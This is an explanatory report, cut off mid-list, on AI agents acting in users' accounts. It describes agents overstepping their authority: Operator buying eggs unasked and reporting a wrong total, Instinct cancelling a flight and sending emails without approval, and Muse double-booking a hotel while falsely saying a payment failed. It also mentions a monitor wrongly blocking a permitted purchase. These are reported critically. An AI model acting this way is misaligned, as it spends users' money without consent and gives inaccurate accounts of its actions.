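# Reliability failures of consumer AI agents that act in users' accounts

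## How an agent acts inside a user's account

A consumer agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a private person by operating websites, apps, email or the telephone. A chatbot answers questions or drafts text and leaves the person to act on it, whereas an agent can receive an email, work out a reply and send it, as *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) explains. People also use agents to shop, book restaurants, hotels and flights, seek refunds and handle second-hand sales. Most of these tasks require the agent to work inside the user's own account, with the user's name, address and card attached. Prompt injection, in which hostile web pages plant instructions for an agent to follow, is a different problem from the errors examined here, and OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists the two as separate risks.

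### The main products

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, at first only to US subscribers on its expensive Pro plan. *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes it as an agent with its own browser for repetitive chores such as filling in forms and ordering groceries. In July 2025 OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), which OpenAI now marks as outdated, includes a sample request to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. OpenAI unveiled its newest personal agents, called "dots", on September 29, 2026, and says they can schedule meetings, arrange travel, budget and write software, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On November 13 OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay for things, again for US Pro subscribers first.

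Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025. The browser runs on the user's own computer, and Perplexity advertised it for booking meetings, sending email and buying things.

Instinct is an AI assistant from a start-up of the same name. Users message it by text or WhatsApp, and it can chase refunds or book hotels for them (BriefTea, *New AI app Instinct handles life admin by texting a phone number*, September 2026). It was still invite-only on August 21, 2026 (ClawBeat, *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing*, 2026). Investors gave the company $250 million in August, and *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) reports another $1 billion in September.

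Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched Muse for US adults on September 8, 2026. The basic version is free. Meta's claims are the broadest of the four. Its *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate, get more money for a used car and lower a bill, and that it keeps working after the user has closed the app.

Nobody outside these companies can say with much confidence how many people use the agents. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, but that covers all of the company's products. Nearly 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT at the end of the third quarter, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), and the Pro subscribers who can use the wallet are only some of them. Meta gave no user number when it launched Muse.

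### One booking, step by step

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the loop in which Operator works. The software takes a screenshot of the browser and passes it to the model. The model writes out reasoning about what to do next, taking into account the earlier screenshots and its earlier actions. It then issues one action, such as a click, a scroll or some typing. A new screenshot shows the result, and the loop repeats until the model judges that it has finished or that it needs the user.

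GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025) is a transcript of OpenAI's launch broadcast, in which a presenter typed a request for a table for two at Beretta, a San Francisco restaurant, at 7 that evening through the reservation site OpenTable. Operator started a browser on a remote computer, opened OpenTable and searched for the restaurant. The site set his location to Virginia, but Operator changed it to San Francisco because he had earlier saved a standing instruction about where he lived. There was no table at 7:00, so Operator asked whether to book one at 7:45. He agreed, but somebody else took the table before Operator could book it. He told it to try 8:15, and the broadcast moved on to groceries before showing the result.

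Two things went wrong even in this small errand, which took about a minute. The wrong city was an error on the page that the agent could read and correct. The lost table is harder to handle because the agent acts on a snapshot of the page, which may be out of date by the time it acts. OpenTable clearly reported that the table was gone, so the error did no harm. If the page had frozen instead, the agent would have had to guess whether the booking existed, and trying again might have created a second one.

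The agent's last step is to report to the user, using the same model and screenshots as the earlier steps. If the agent has misread a page, its report will probably repeat the mistake. The report can also leave out events the agent didn't see. In the grocery part of the demonstration, the presenter took over the browser and increased the quantity of eggs. Operator takes no screenshots while the user is in control, so he told it about the change afterwards.

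How the user words a request can affect whether the agent succeeds. OpenAI published results from a handful of its own trials, with ten attempts at each. Operator found a London concert hall for a given day in eight of ten attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and suggested looking in the site's filters, and in three of ten when it did not. The sample is small and the model is nearly two years old, but the results show one task going well or badly because of details that a person would hardly think to mention. Such slips can accumulate over a long task.

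### Ways into an account

The most limited form of access is a connector, an official link through which a service gives an agent defined access to an account, without the agent using the website as a person would. The service determines which operations exist, and the user chooses among them. ChatGPT agent connects to Google Drive this way, and Muse users can let the agent read their email but not send any. Such a limit holds however badly the model misunderstands an instruction, as long as the software around the model enforces the limit. Most websites offer no connector, as one of Operator's developers pointed out in the launch broadcast, so OpenAI trained a model to use the ordinary screen, mouse and keyboard.

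An agent that uses the ordinary screen needs a logged-in session, in which the website treats whoever controls the browser as the account holder. When a person signs in, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser. The browser sends the cookie with every later request, and the site accepts it in place of the password. An agent controlling the browser can then do almost anything the site lets the customer do, such as change the delivery address, cancel an order or pay with the card on file. Sessions also last a long time. The presenter had signed in to Instacart, the grocery service, some time before the broadcast, and he said he would stay signed in until the cookies were cleared.

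Where an agent's browser runs affects how the agent gets access to the user's accounts. Operator and Muse use browsers in their companies' data centres, so the user has to sign in to each service afresh or hand over a password. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) compares Muse to a computer sitting on Meta's servers. Comet runs on the user's own machine, where the user may already be signed in to dozens of sites.

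An agent with access to saved passwords can also open new sessions by itself. Meta says that Muse can use a person's saved passwords without seeing them, and at the launch it promised support for the password manager 1Password. Keeping the password from the model is a sensible defence against leaks, but it does not prevent a mistaken order, because the session works the same whoever typed the password.

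An agent can also pay through the user's session if the shop already holds the user's card. At other shops, Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe that generates a single-use card number. ChatGPT Wallet lets users link their existing cards and keep their protections, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). A single-use number limits what a thief can do with it, but it doesn't prevent the agent from buying the wrong item.

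An agent may also act by phone. Eli Tan, a *New York Times* reviewer quoted in The Week's *Muse* (2026), had Muse call his dental insurer. Muse gave his member number, answered a security question, waited on hold and, as he had asked, connected him once a representative picked up. On a call, the agent has no buttons to click, and what it can get done depends on what the person at the other end will agree to.

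A user who gives an agent access to email may unknowingly give it access to other accounts too, because some sites email sign-in codes. During the Operator broadcast, the presenter signed in to StubHub, a ticket marketplace, with a code that the site emailed to him. An agent with permission to read that mailbox could have fetched the code.

### What the website can see

A website receives requests, clicks and keystrokes, together with the account holder's cookie. None of these shows whether a person or an agent is using the account. Tan watched Muse work in a small window and wrote that it "navigated websites like a human with a mouse and cursor", which is roughly how it looks to the website too.

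Sites have some clues that an agent is acting for the user. OpenTable probably placed its customer in Virginia because of the remote browser's network address, and a site can treat data-centre addresses as suspicious. But people who connect through an office network or a privacy service can look much the same, and a browser on the user's own computer gives no such sign. Many sites also use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep software out. Operator hands these to its user, so a solved puzzle correctly shows that a human is present, but the agent then carries on. The insurer's security question had a similar weakness, because it tested only whether the caller knew the answer.

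As a result, the company's records will usually show the account holder doing everything the agent did. The account holder also faces any penalties. Resy, another reservation service, has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

### Reading, acting and undoing

When an agent only reads, such as to compare fares, check opening hours or summarise the morning's mail, it can usually do no worse than give the user a wrong answer, which the user can still check. When it acts, it changes something outside the conversation. Grush (2026), in *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse*, argues that a chatbot tends to make a single mistake that people can ignore or correct, while an agent that completes several steps unattended builds each step on the previous mistake.

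An irreversible action is one that nobody can undo, or can undo only at a cost, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. A button's label gives little indication of whether an action is reversible. "Cancel" may cost nothing on a flexible hotel room but forfeit the whole price of a cheap air fare, so an agent has to find and understand the terms to know which applies. The Operator presenter had this difficulty when he called the restaurant booking "sort of irreversible" and immediately added that one can of course cancel a reservation.

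Disclosure is easy to overlook because it involves no purchase, but an agent that types a home address or a medical detail into a web form can't undo it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that staff manually tested eight tasks in which accidental disclosure was likely, and the agent shared nothing by mistake in any of them.

### Scope of authority

An agent's scope of authority is what the user has allowed it to decide and do, as opposed to what its access makes possible. With a connector, access can closely match authority. Muse's permissions, for instance, can cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time. In a logged-in session, access is nearly always far wider than the task requires, and only the user's request, made in ordinary language, defines the agent's authority.

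Requests in ordinary language leave details unstated. In the broadcast, the presenter uploaded a photograph of a shopping list that said "eggs", and Operator put organic eggs in the basket. His colleague called the choice reasonable, and perhaps it was, but organic eggs generally cost more and nobody had asked for them. When the restaurant had a table at 7:45 instead of 7:00, Operator checked with the user. It is hard to state a rule that lets the agent choose the eggs but leaves the reservation time to the user. A good human assistant would rely on knowing the person.

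The makers also set their own limits, which have changed. OpenAI trained Operator to decline all banking transactions. Less than two years later, Tan gave Muse access to his bank accounts, Gmail, Ticketmaster and OpenTable to get the most out of it.

### The confirmation step

The main safeguard against an agent that oversteps is the confirmation step, a point at which the agent must stop and get the user's approval before it acts. All of OpenAI's and Meta's agents described above have one for purchases. They do not all work alike. In Operator and ChatGPT agent the request for approval is something the model has learned to make, so the model can also fail to make it. OpenAI's system card names exactly that failure as a risk. In the company's own tests ChatGPT agent asked when it should have in 91% of cases, about the same as Operator, and in 100% of cases that involved completing a financial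 transaction. (OpenAI thinks the 91% is too low, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the scoring.)

Meta put the check outside the agent, in a separate program called Sentinel that controls what Muse can send to the internet. Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user. ChatGPT Wallet likewise requires the user to authorise each purchase and pass a security check. This design looks sounder than relying on the model to ask for approval, because a model that fails to ask cannot bypass the check. However, Sentinel has to distinguish sensitive actions from routine ones, and it may misclassify some.

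Asking for approval more often would not necessarily make the user safer. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has already authorised them. Users may also approve a one-line summary without checking the date, the quantity or the cancellation terms on the page behind it.

In *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026), technology reviewer Sanuj Bhatia describes how an agent called Instinct sent an email without his confirmation. He was using it to draft a reply to a company's press officer, and it sent the email before he had decided what to say. Nothing bad came of it, and Instinct handled most of what he gave it that month well, including some fairly complicated tasks. He has since told it to always ask for permission first, but this safeguard depends on the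 model following the instruction.

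## OpenAI's Operator and the eggs bought without confirmation

About two weeks after its launch, Operator skipped the confirmation step and bought eggs that technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler had not asked it to buy. Fowler describes the purchase in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). His account is unusually well supported because he ran the test himself, a charge appeared on his card, the eggs arrived at his door, and OpenAI admitted the mistake. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, lists the incident under February 7, 2025.

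### The purchase

Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. Operator needed him to log in to grocery delivery services so it could search. He did so without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there.

Operator first found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

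The eggs cost $13.19, more than twice the Mercato price. Instacart added $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag, and Operator added a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip. Fees and the tip made up more than half of the $31.43 total. Operator declined an Instacart membership.

Operator told Fowler about the purchase only afterwards and gave the total as $19.68. He thinks the checkout screen probably obscured some of the fees. That may partly explain the figure, but no combination of the charges on his bill adds up to $19.68, so Operator may also have misread a number or reported an earlier estimate.

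Fowler could not establish why Operator bought the eggs. His remark about checking the final price may have contributed. Delivery sites often show the full fees only at checkout, so an agent looking for the final price may need to open that page, where one click places the order. This is a guess, and it wouldn't excuse the purchase, since he had asked Operator to find eggs, not to buy them.

In the same week of testing, Operator booked a restaurant table and changed a Facebook privacy setting, but it got a date wrong on a calendar and failed to negotiate with a live customer service agent. When Fowler asked it to find a cheaper internet plan in his Comcast account, it reported one for $13 a month. The plan actually cost $13 less than the $68 he was paying, and Operator had missed the minus sign. When he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator gave the right total and noted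 that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. A follow-up question was enough to correct the error because Operator had only been reading, whereas Fowler didn't learn of the error with the eggs until he had paid for them.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that it knew of other cases. It had begun introducing stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations, in which the model should ask by default. Yash Kumar, who worked on Operator at OpenAI, told AARP, the American organisation for older people, that the agent could do a lot but "also fails miserably at a lot of things".

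### What OpenAI had promised and measured

OpenAI had anticipated this kind of failure. Its earlier paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a hypothetical agent that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan when it should have bought supplies locally. The user notices too late to get a refund.

OpenAI also set out its rules for Operator in the system card, the safety report that it publishes with a model. In one example, an agent shops for shoes. Searching for them and opening the checkout page are steps towards the purchase, but completing it is a risky action that needs a safeguard. OpenAI wanted Operator to get explicit confirmation before making financial transactions, sending emails or deleting calendar events. It trained the model to refuse some tasks, such as buying shares. On email and certain other sensitive sites, a "watch mode" paused Operator whenever the user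 became inactive or left the page. This might have stopped the egg order when Fowler walked away, but watch mode evidently did not cover Instacart.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the model 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks, such as purchases and email management, with none of the safeguards in place. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious:

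- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases in which the model wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

With only 100 prompts, the true error rate for such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 21%. The medication reminder is probably the most worrying of the five. It involved no payment, so a safeguard that covered only payments would have missed it.

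OpenAI then tested how often the finished model asked for approval. Across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%, but didn't explain how it made that estimate. All these figures are nearly two years old, and OpenAI has replaced the model several times since.

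### Why a 92% rate leaves unapproved purchases

Suppose someone had used the original Operator for 50 purchases in a year, and it had an independent 92% chance of asking for confirmation each time. It would have failed to ask an average of four times (50 × 0.08). The chance of it asking all 50 times is about 1.5% (0.92⁵⁰), so at least one unapproved purchase would have been almost certain. Even with ten purchases, the chance of at least one is 57%.

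Most of these purchases would have been harmless, because the user usually wanted the item. Harm occurs when the agent both makes a mistake and fails to ask. If 5% of purchases contain a serious mistake, the rate in OpenAI's 100 prompts, and the two failures are independent, then 0.4% of purchases (0.05 × 0.08) would be both mistaken and unapproved. A user making 50 purchases a year would have about an 18% chance of at least one such purchase. Across 100,000 such users, there would be about 20,000 a year.

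Assuming independence probably overstates the agent's reliability. A model that misreads "find" as "buy" may also conclude that the user has already approved the purchase, and so not ask for confirmation. If failures often happen this way, the agent is less likely to ask when it is about to do something the user didn't want. The 92% is also an average over 20 kinds of action, and OpenAI published no separate figure for purchases in January 2025.

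### Later versions of the test

In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to a model based on o3, one of its reasoning models, and repeated the test. OpenAI (2025) reports a rate of 94% overall and 100% for financial transactions. This is the most direct evidence that the company fixed the fault Fowler had run into, but it is weak because the sample was small. The test had 607 tasks in 20 categories, an average of about 30 per category. If about 30 tasks were financial transactions, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

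ChatGPT agent scored about the same in July. With those results, OpenAI restated the rates for the two Operator models as 90.8% and 92.1%, a point or two below the original figures, so differences of that size between versions mean little.

OpenAI changed both the test and the safeguard in March 2026. Until then, it had trained a single policy on confirmations into the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company now writes the policy into the instructions the model receives when it runs, and trains the model to follow them. This lets OpenAI change the rules quickly and lets outside developers adapt them for their own products. OpenAI introduced an improved version of the test at the same time and used it again in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The figures below for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, come second-hand from a summary by Tabbit and apply to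 the variant called Terra.

| Date | Model | General rate of asking | High-stakes messages | Financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator (GPT-4o) | 92% | not reported | not reported |
| May 2025 | Operator (o3) | 94% | not reported | 100% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91% | 99.9% | 100% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
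| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 98% | 98% |

The general rate hardly changed in eighteen months, although the models improved greatly in other ways and the newer test may be harder. At least in the tests, the agents almost always asked before spending money. They still failed to ask roughly one time in seventeen for other actions that needed approval.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a test of what the agent does, rather than whether it asks for confirmation. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace applications and gave them tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task could still be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, had a 38.0% rate of unauthorised transactions without the written confirmation policy and 7.4% with it. For GPT-6 Astra the rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. The policy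 made less difference for Astra because Astra was much less likely to overstep without it. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary shopping and aren't comparable with the 92%.

Astra also powers OpenAI's dots, which keep working for long periods. For dots, OpenAI adapted a second model, Auto-review, to check certain actions and block those it classifies as unsafe. Auto-review did somewhat less well when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action. OpenAI had promised after the egg purchase to get better at detecting this kind of ambiguity.

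Longer sequences of tasks also led dots to overstep more often. OpenAI gave the agent an initial task, several related tasks and then a final one, often changing its permissions without telling it. With five tasks in between, dots overstepped to a moderate degree in 8.6% of runs, for instance by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, the rate was 19.7%. OpenAI found no severe breaches in this test.

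### The cost of asking

None of the rates in the table penalizes unnecessary confirmations, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. Fowler considered Operator's constant pausing for information one of its biggest limitations, although it failed to pause before paying that same week. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, expected confirmations to save users from important mistakes but also reduce the time they saved. OpenAI also has an interest in limiting the questions, and it tracks unnecessary requests for confirmation in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

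Lost time may be a smaller problem than approval by reflex, which Meta's executives worry that frequent requests will cause. The arithmetic supports their concern. If an agent asks for confirmation before a share *r* of its mistakes, and the user notices a share *c* of those, then confirmations stop *r* × *c* of all mistakes. OpenAI's figures of 92% for *r* and about 90% for *r* × *c* are consistent only if *c* is around 98%. Users would have to catch nearly every mistake they are shown, which seems optimistic by their thirtieth request of the week.

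Suppose OpenAI raised *r* to 100% by making the agent ask much more often, and its users, tired of the questions, then caught only 70% of the mistakes. Confirmations would stop 70% of the mistakes instead of 90%, so three times as many would get through. The 70% is invented. To find the real figure, someone would have to watch people use an agent for weeks and slip errors into the requests they approve. OpenAI's data on how often the agent asks doesn't measure how closely users pay attention.

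A company can also use software to block suspicious actions without consulting the user, but that software makes mistakes too. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI sent ChatGPT agent a photo of a faulty Philips smart bulb and asked it to order a replacement from Amazon. A security monitor interfered, wrongly concluding that he had never asked to buy a bulb or visit Amazon. This was the opposite of Operator's mistake, which was to assume permission that Fowler had never given.

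For purchases, the best compromise is probably for software to require the user's approval once, just before payment, roughly as ChatGPT Wallet does. One question per order is unlikely to tire users, and it would have given Fowler the chance to refuse the eggs. The question must also show the right price, and Operator might well have asked him to approve $19.68 if it had written the request itself.

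## Instinct and the flight cancelled when a user asked for the terms

In August 2026 a user asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight, and Instinct cancelled the flight. A check before payment would have prevented Fowler's egg purchase, but it probably wouldn't have prevented this cancellation, because cancelling a ticket doesn't normally involve a payment.

There is much less evidence for this incident than for the eggs. It comes from one user's post on X, which Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) summarises. The number in the post's web address encodes the time of posting, which was August 25. Neither Instinct nor the airline appears to have confirmed the story. Direct Message News says Instinct "cancelled flights" but describes only this one cancellation.

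Nobody has reported what the ticket cost, what the airline charged for the cancellation, or whether the user got back the money or the seat. Depending on the ticket, the user may have lost almost nothing or the whole fare, and may then have had to pay a higher fare to travel. The user presumably wanted the terms in order to decide whether to cancel, but Instinct cancelled the flight before they could decide.

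### How a lookup can become a cancellation

Instinct's logs are not public, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is that finding out the fee and cancelling the flight required nearly the same clicks. A travel site may publish general fare rules but calculate the exact fee only once the customer has started to cancel. On such a site, an agent might go through these steps:

1. It opens the booking in the user's logged-in session.
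2. It reads the fare rules, which cover several ticket types and don't give an amount for this one.
3. It clicks "Cancel booking". Despite the label, this only opens a form.
4. It selects the passenger and the flight, and clicks "Continue".
5. The site shows the fee and the refund. **A safe agent stops here**, reports both figures and leaves the page.
6. It clicks "Confirm", and the airline cancels the ticket.

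A person who wants to know the fee may well go as far as step 5, so an agent that refused to click anything labelled "Cancel" would be safe but often could not answer the question. The agent has to recognise that the button in step 3 is harmless and the one in step 6 is not, although both may look like the next step in a form.

Stopping when the fee appears may not prevent an unwanted cancellation. Direct Message News adds, citing unnamed reports, that Instinct cancelled the flight before showing the costs. Instinct may have seen the fee and continued without telling the user, or the site may have cancelled the ticket at step 4 and shown the refund only afterwards. In the second case, an agent that waited for the fee to appear would have stopped too late. It is safer for an agent to stop before pressing any button that might complete the cancellation, even if it then has to tell the user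 that the exact fee is unavailable.

The model may instead have read a request about cancellation as a request to cancel. Or Instinct may have phoned the airline, since it has its own phone as well as a computer (Constantin, 2026, *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*). An airline employee asked about cancelling might have offered to do it straight away, and Instinct could easily have said yes. The user's exact message and Instinct's record of its clicks and calls would probably show what happened.

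Operator's egg purchase may have happened in a similar way, if the agent opened the checkout page just to see the full price. If both inferences are right, agents from two companies made much the same mistake eighteen months apart.

### Keeping lookups apart from actions

One remedy is to prevent the agent from making changes while it looks something up. An airline could offer a connector with separate operations for checking the cancellation fee and cancelling the ticket, and the user could permit only the first.

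Instinct already has something like this for bank accounts. PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant's Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Instinct began offering US users a read-only link through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks. The link lets Instinct see a balance but not move the money. It doesn't stop an agent that also has the user's card from spending.

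Restricting an agent on an ordinary website is harder. Browsers generally send a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to submit a form. Software around the agent could block POST requests whenever the user has asked only for information. But many sites also use POST for searches and price quotes, so the block would stop many harmless lookups, quite possibly including the one for the cancellation fee.

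Part of Instinct's appeal is that it works without connectors. The software company Vellum summarises Instinct's pitch as an assistant that uses a phone and a computer the way a human would. Instinct can therefore deal with businesses that have built nothing for agents, but it has to work out for itself which clicks are safe.

When the software can't tell the two apart, the agent has to ask the user. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a law firm's advice to travel companies, suggests that an AI concierge could require the customer to confirm the destination, dates, number of travellers, total price and cancellation terms before a non-refundable booking. The firm sees little value in a final screen that says only "Are you sure?" The same list would work for cancellations, with the refund in place of the price. In the flight case, a request for approval that stated the fee would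 have given the user the information they had asked for.

### The $200 restaurant fee

A man in Los Angeles posted on X on September 1 that he had to pay a $200 fee for a restaurant table that Instinct had booked without his authorisation. This too rests on a single post, again summarised by Direct Message News. (Instinct also made so many booking attempts on Resy that the service temporarily suspended another user's account.)

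Direct Message News calls the charge a cancellation fee in the article but a no-show fee in the headline. A cancellation fee would mean that somebody cancelled the table too late to avoid a charge, so the man may have had some warning. A no-show fee would suggest that he learned of the booking only when the restaurant charged him. Nobody has reported which is correct, or whether the restaurant or Instinct refunded the money.

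It is also unclear what he had asked for. He might have asked for suggestions and got a booking, which would make this another case of Instinct acting when asked only for information. He might also have asked for a table and set conditions that Instinct ignored, or he might not have mentioned restaurants at all.

A restaurant booking is often free to make, but by accepting the restaurant's terms, the customer may agree to pay for cancelling or not turning up. An agent that asks for approval only before a payment would make the booking without asking. It would do better to treat this booking as a commitment of up to $200 and ask first.

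### Emails sent without approval

Two named users independently described Instinct sending emails without permission, which makes this the best-supported complaint about it. Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, wrote in August that Instinct had sent an "innocuous" email on her behalf without checking with her. She disconnected her email and wrote, "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero." The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) quotes her post.

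Instinct sent Bhatia's unfinished reply to a press officer. He had started using the agent in about September, so Instinct had not eliminated the problem in the weeks after Stanton's complaint. Both emails turned out to be harmless, but only by luck, since neither user had the chance to stop them. Muse lets users give it permission to read email but not send it. That setting would have stopped both emails, but it would also have made the agent less useful to Bhatia, who relied on it to answer messages he wasn't getting round to.

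Stanton's reaction to one harmless email makes sense if she took the email as evidence about how Instinct decides when to act. An agent that sends a trivial message without asking may do the same with an important one, and the user has little way of knowing in advance.

### Instinct's response and funding

Instinct told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking testers' concerns seriously, according to The AI Downside, a blog that collects criticisms of AI. The blog reported this on August 27, before the restaurant complaint, so the statement can't have been a reply to that complaint. Instinct does not appear to have publicly answered the complaints about the flight or the $200 fee.

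Instinct's one clearly reported fix concerned stored data. An early tester, Claire Vo, disconnected Instinct from her Google account and still received a summary of her inbox hours later. The bot told her that it had kept her emails in plain text for later searches, though a model's account of its own storage isn't strong evidence. Another tester, Peter Yang, said that Instinct would not delete his Gmail records until the company added a tool for it after public complaints. Bhatia notes that users still have to request the deletion. The tool does not stop an agent from sending an email or cancelling a flight.

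Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on August 26, describes an "autonomous personal assistant" that acts on the user's behalf and may engage third parties to complete tasks. This description does not specify which actions a particular request authorises.

Investors kept raising Instinct's valuation despite the complaints. They valued it at about $2.5 billion in late August, roughly five times as much as a few weeks earlier, and at $10 billion in September, when it raised $1 billion. Constantin names Sequoia Capital, Benchmark Capital and Coatue as the investors. Noah Shinn, a former research scientist at the AI company Sierra, founded Instinct. Vellum cites a Forbes report that he registered the company only in April 2026. Instinct was looking for more computing power as it faced new competition from Meta, according to The Information's *Personal AI App Instinct Faces Compute Crunch*.

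Direct Message News argues that such a valuation is a bet that users, shops and card networks will bear the cost of the agent's mistakes. This is speculation about the motives of investors, who may have expected the company to grow quickly and fix its faults. The only loss with a known amount is $200, which Instinct could easily refund. The argument would be stronger if the same faults persisted once Instinct had millions of users.

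### Users who found it dependable

Other users were very satisfied. Neely (2026), a business adviser in Sydney, writes in *Instinct invite* that he had tried many assistants and Instinct was the first to become part of his daily routine. He uses it for a morning news brief, research, drafting, his inbox and bookings, and says it follows through. He reports no mistakes. He says he has no affiliation with the company, though his post includes an invitation link, and people who share such links are usually enthusiasts.

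Bhatia also reports that Instinct tracked flight prices for him, collected insurance quotes, shortlisted hotels and contacted airlines about missing loyalty points. He says it built an interactive wedding invitation that no supplier he contacted could make within his budget. The trade publication Skift credits Instinct with making it possible to book a trip, watch fares and rebook with a few text messages, but considers reliability the harder test still ahead.

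Many of these successes involved finding information, watching for changes or preparing something for the user to check. They are good evidence that Instinct is useful, but weaker evidence that it can safely cancel, book or send, because a mistake in a hotel shortlist does little harm and the user may never notice it.

Nobody outside the company knows how many tasks Instinct has attempted or how many went right, so Direct Message News goes too far the other way when it says that the failures "are not edge cases". A handful of complaints could come from a few thousand tasks or several million. Posts on X are also a poor sample, because users are more likely to post about a cancelled flight than a correct answer about cancellation terms, and some who lose money never post about it. The early users were mostly Silicon Valley insiders, who may give an agent more access than other people would.

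Suppose that checking the terms takes the user five minutes and their time is worth $30 an hour, so an agent that does it for them saves $2.50. If a wrongly cancelled flight costs $500 to replace, the agent is worth using only if it wrongly cancels a flight in fewer than one in 200 lookups. These figures are invented, but replacing a flight will usually cost far more than the user's saved time is worth.

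To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below one in 200, a customer would have to see it look up cancellation terms about 600 times in a row without a wrongful cancellation (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Few people would ask about cancelling a flight that often in a lifetime, so one customer's satisfaction can't establish that an agent meets this standard. Instinct could run the test on dummy bookings, or search its own records for lookups that ended in an action, but it has published no figures from either.

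## Muse and the hotel stay booked twice

In September 2026 Muse told a journalist that his hotel payment had failed and that his card had not been charged. The payment had gone through, and Muse had booked the same stay twice because it lost track of what it had already done. The journalist did want a room, so this case differs from the flight, where Instinct may have mistaken a question for an instruction.

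The Information published the test in *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* within days of Muse's launch. The author was probably Abram Brown, who edits its Weekend section. Most of the details here come from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a French summary of the article. AI agents wrote the summary and no human read it before publication, so the finer points could be wrong. The main events are better supported, because the journalist ran the test himself, had a screenshot of the charge, and needed hotel staff to cancel a room.

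### The order of events

Le Fil IA gives this sequence:

1. The journalist asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, California.
2. He supplied his payment details through a process involving Chase, his bank or card issuer, and Stripe.
3. Muse displayed an error message to the effect that the transaction had failed and the card had not been debited.
4. He showed Muse a screenshot of the charge.
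5. Muse gave him a Marriott confirmation number.
6. There turned out to be two separate bookings, and hotel staff cancelled one.

It is unclear when Muse made the second booking. It may have tried twice before reporting anything, in which case the error message could have been accurate about only one of the attempts. It may have tried again after reporting the failure, perhaps because he asked it to. Or it may have made a new booking in response to the screenshot and given him that booking's number.

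The double booking could also have come from the journalist's use of two Muse accounts. He had to create the second when he couldn't sign in to the first from his own devices. If he asked for the hotel from both, the second may have had no record of the booking made through the first. Le Fil IA doesn't link the sign-in trouble to the double booking, though.

The reported amounts also don't match. The headline figure is $414, but Le Fil IA says the cancellation saved him $408, plus taxes and fees. The $6 difference is too small to be the tax, since Californian cities usually charge hotel guests 10% or more, which would bring $408 to at least $449. The two bookings may have had slightly different prices, or the summary may contain an error.

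He did not lose either amount. Le Fil IA's commentary refers to double billing, but its account of the test describes only one charge, and the staff cancelled the second room before he was charged for it.

### How a lost reply becomes a second booking

Nobody has published Muse's record of the booking, but the events fit a fault that programmers have known about for decades:

1. The agent fills in the form and clicks the button to pay.
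2. The hotel's system receives the request, takes the payment and stores the booking.
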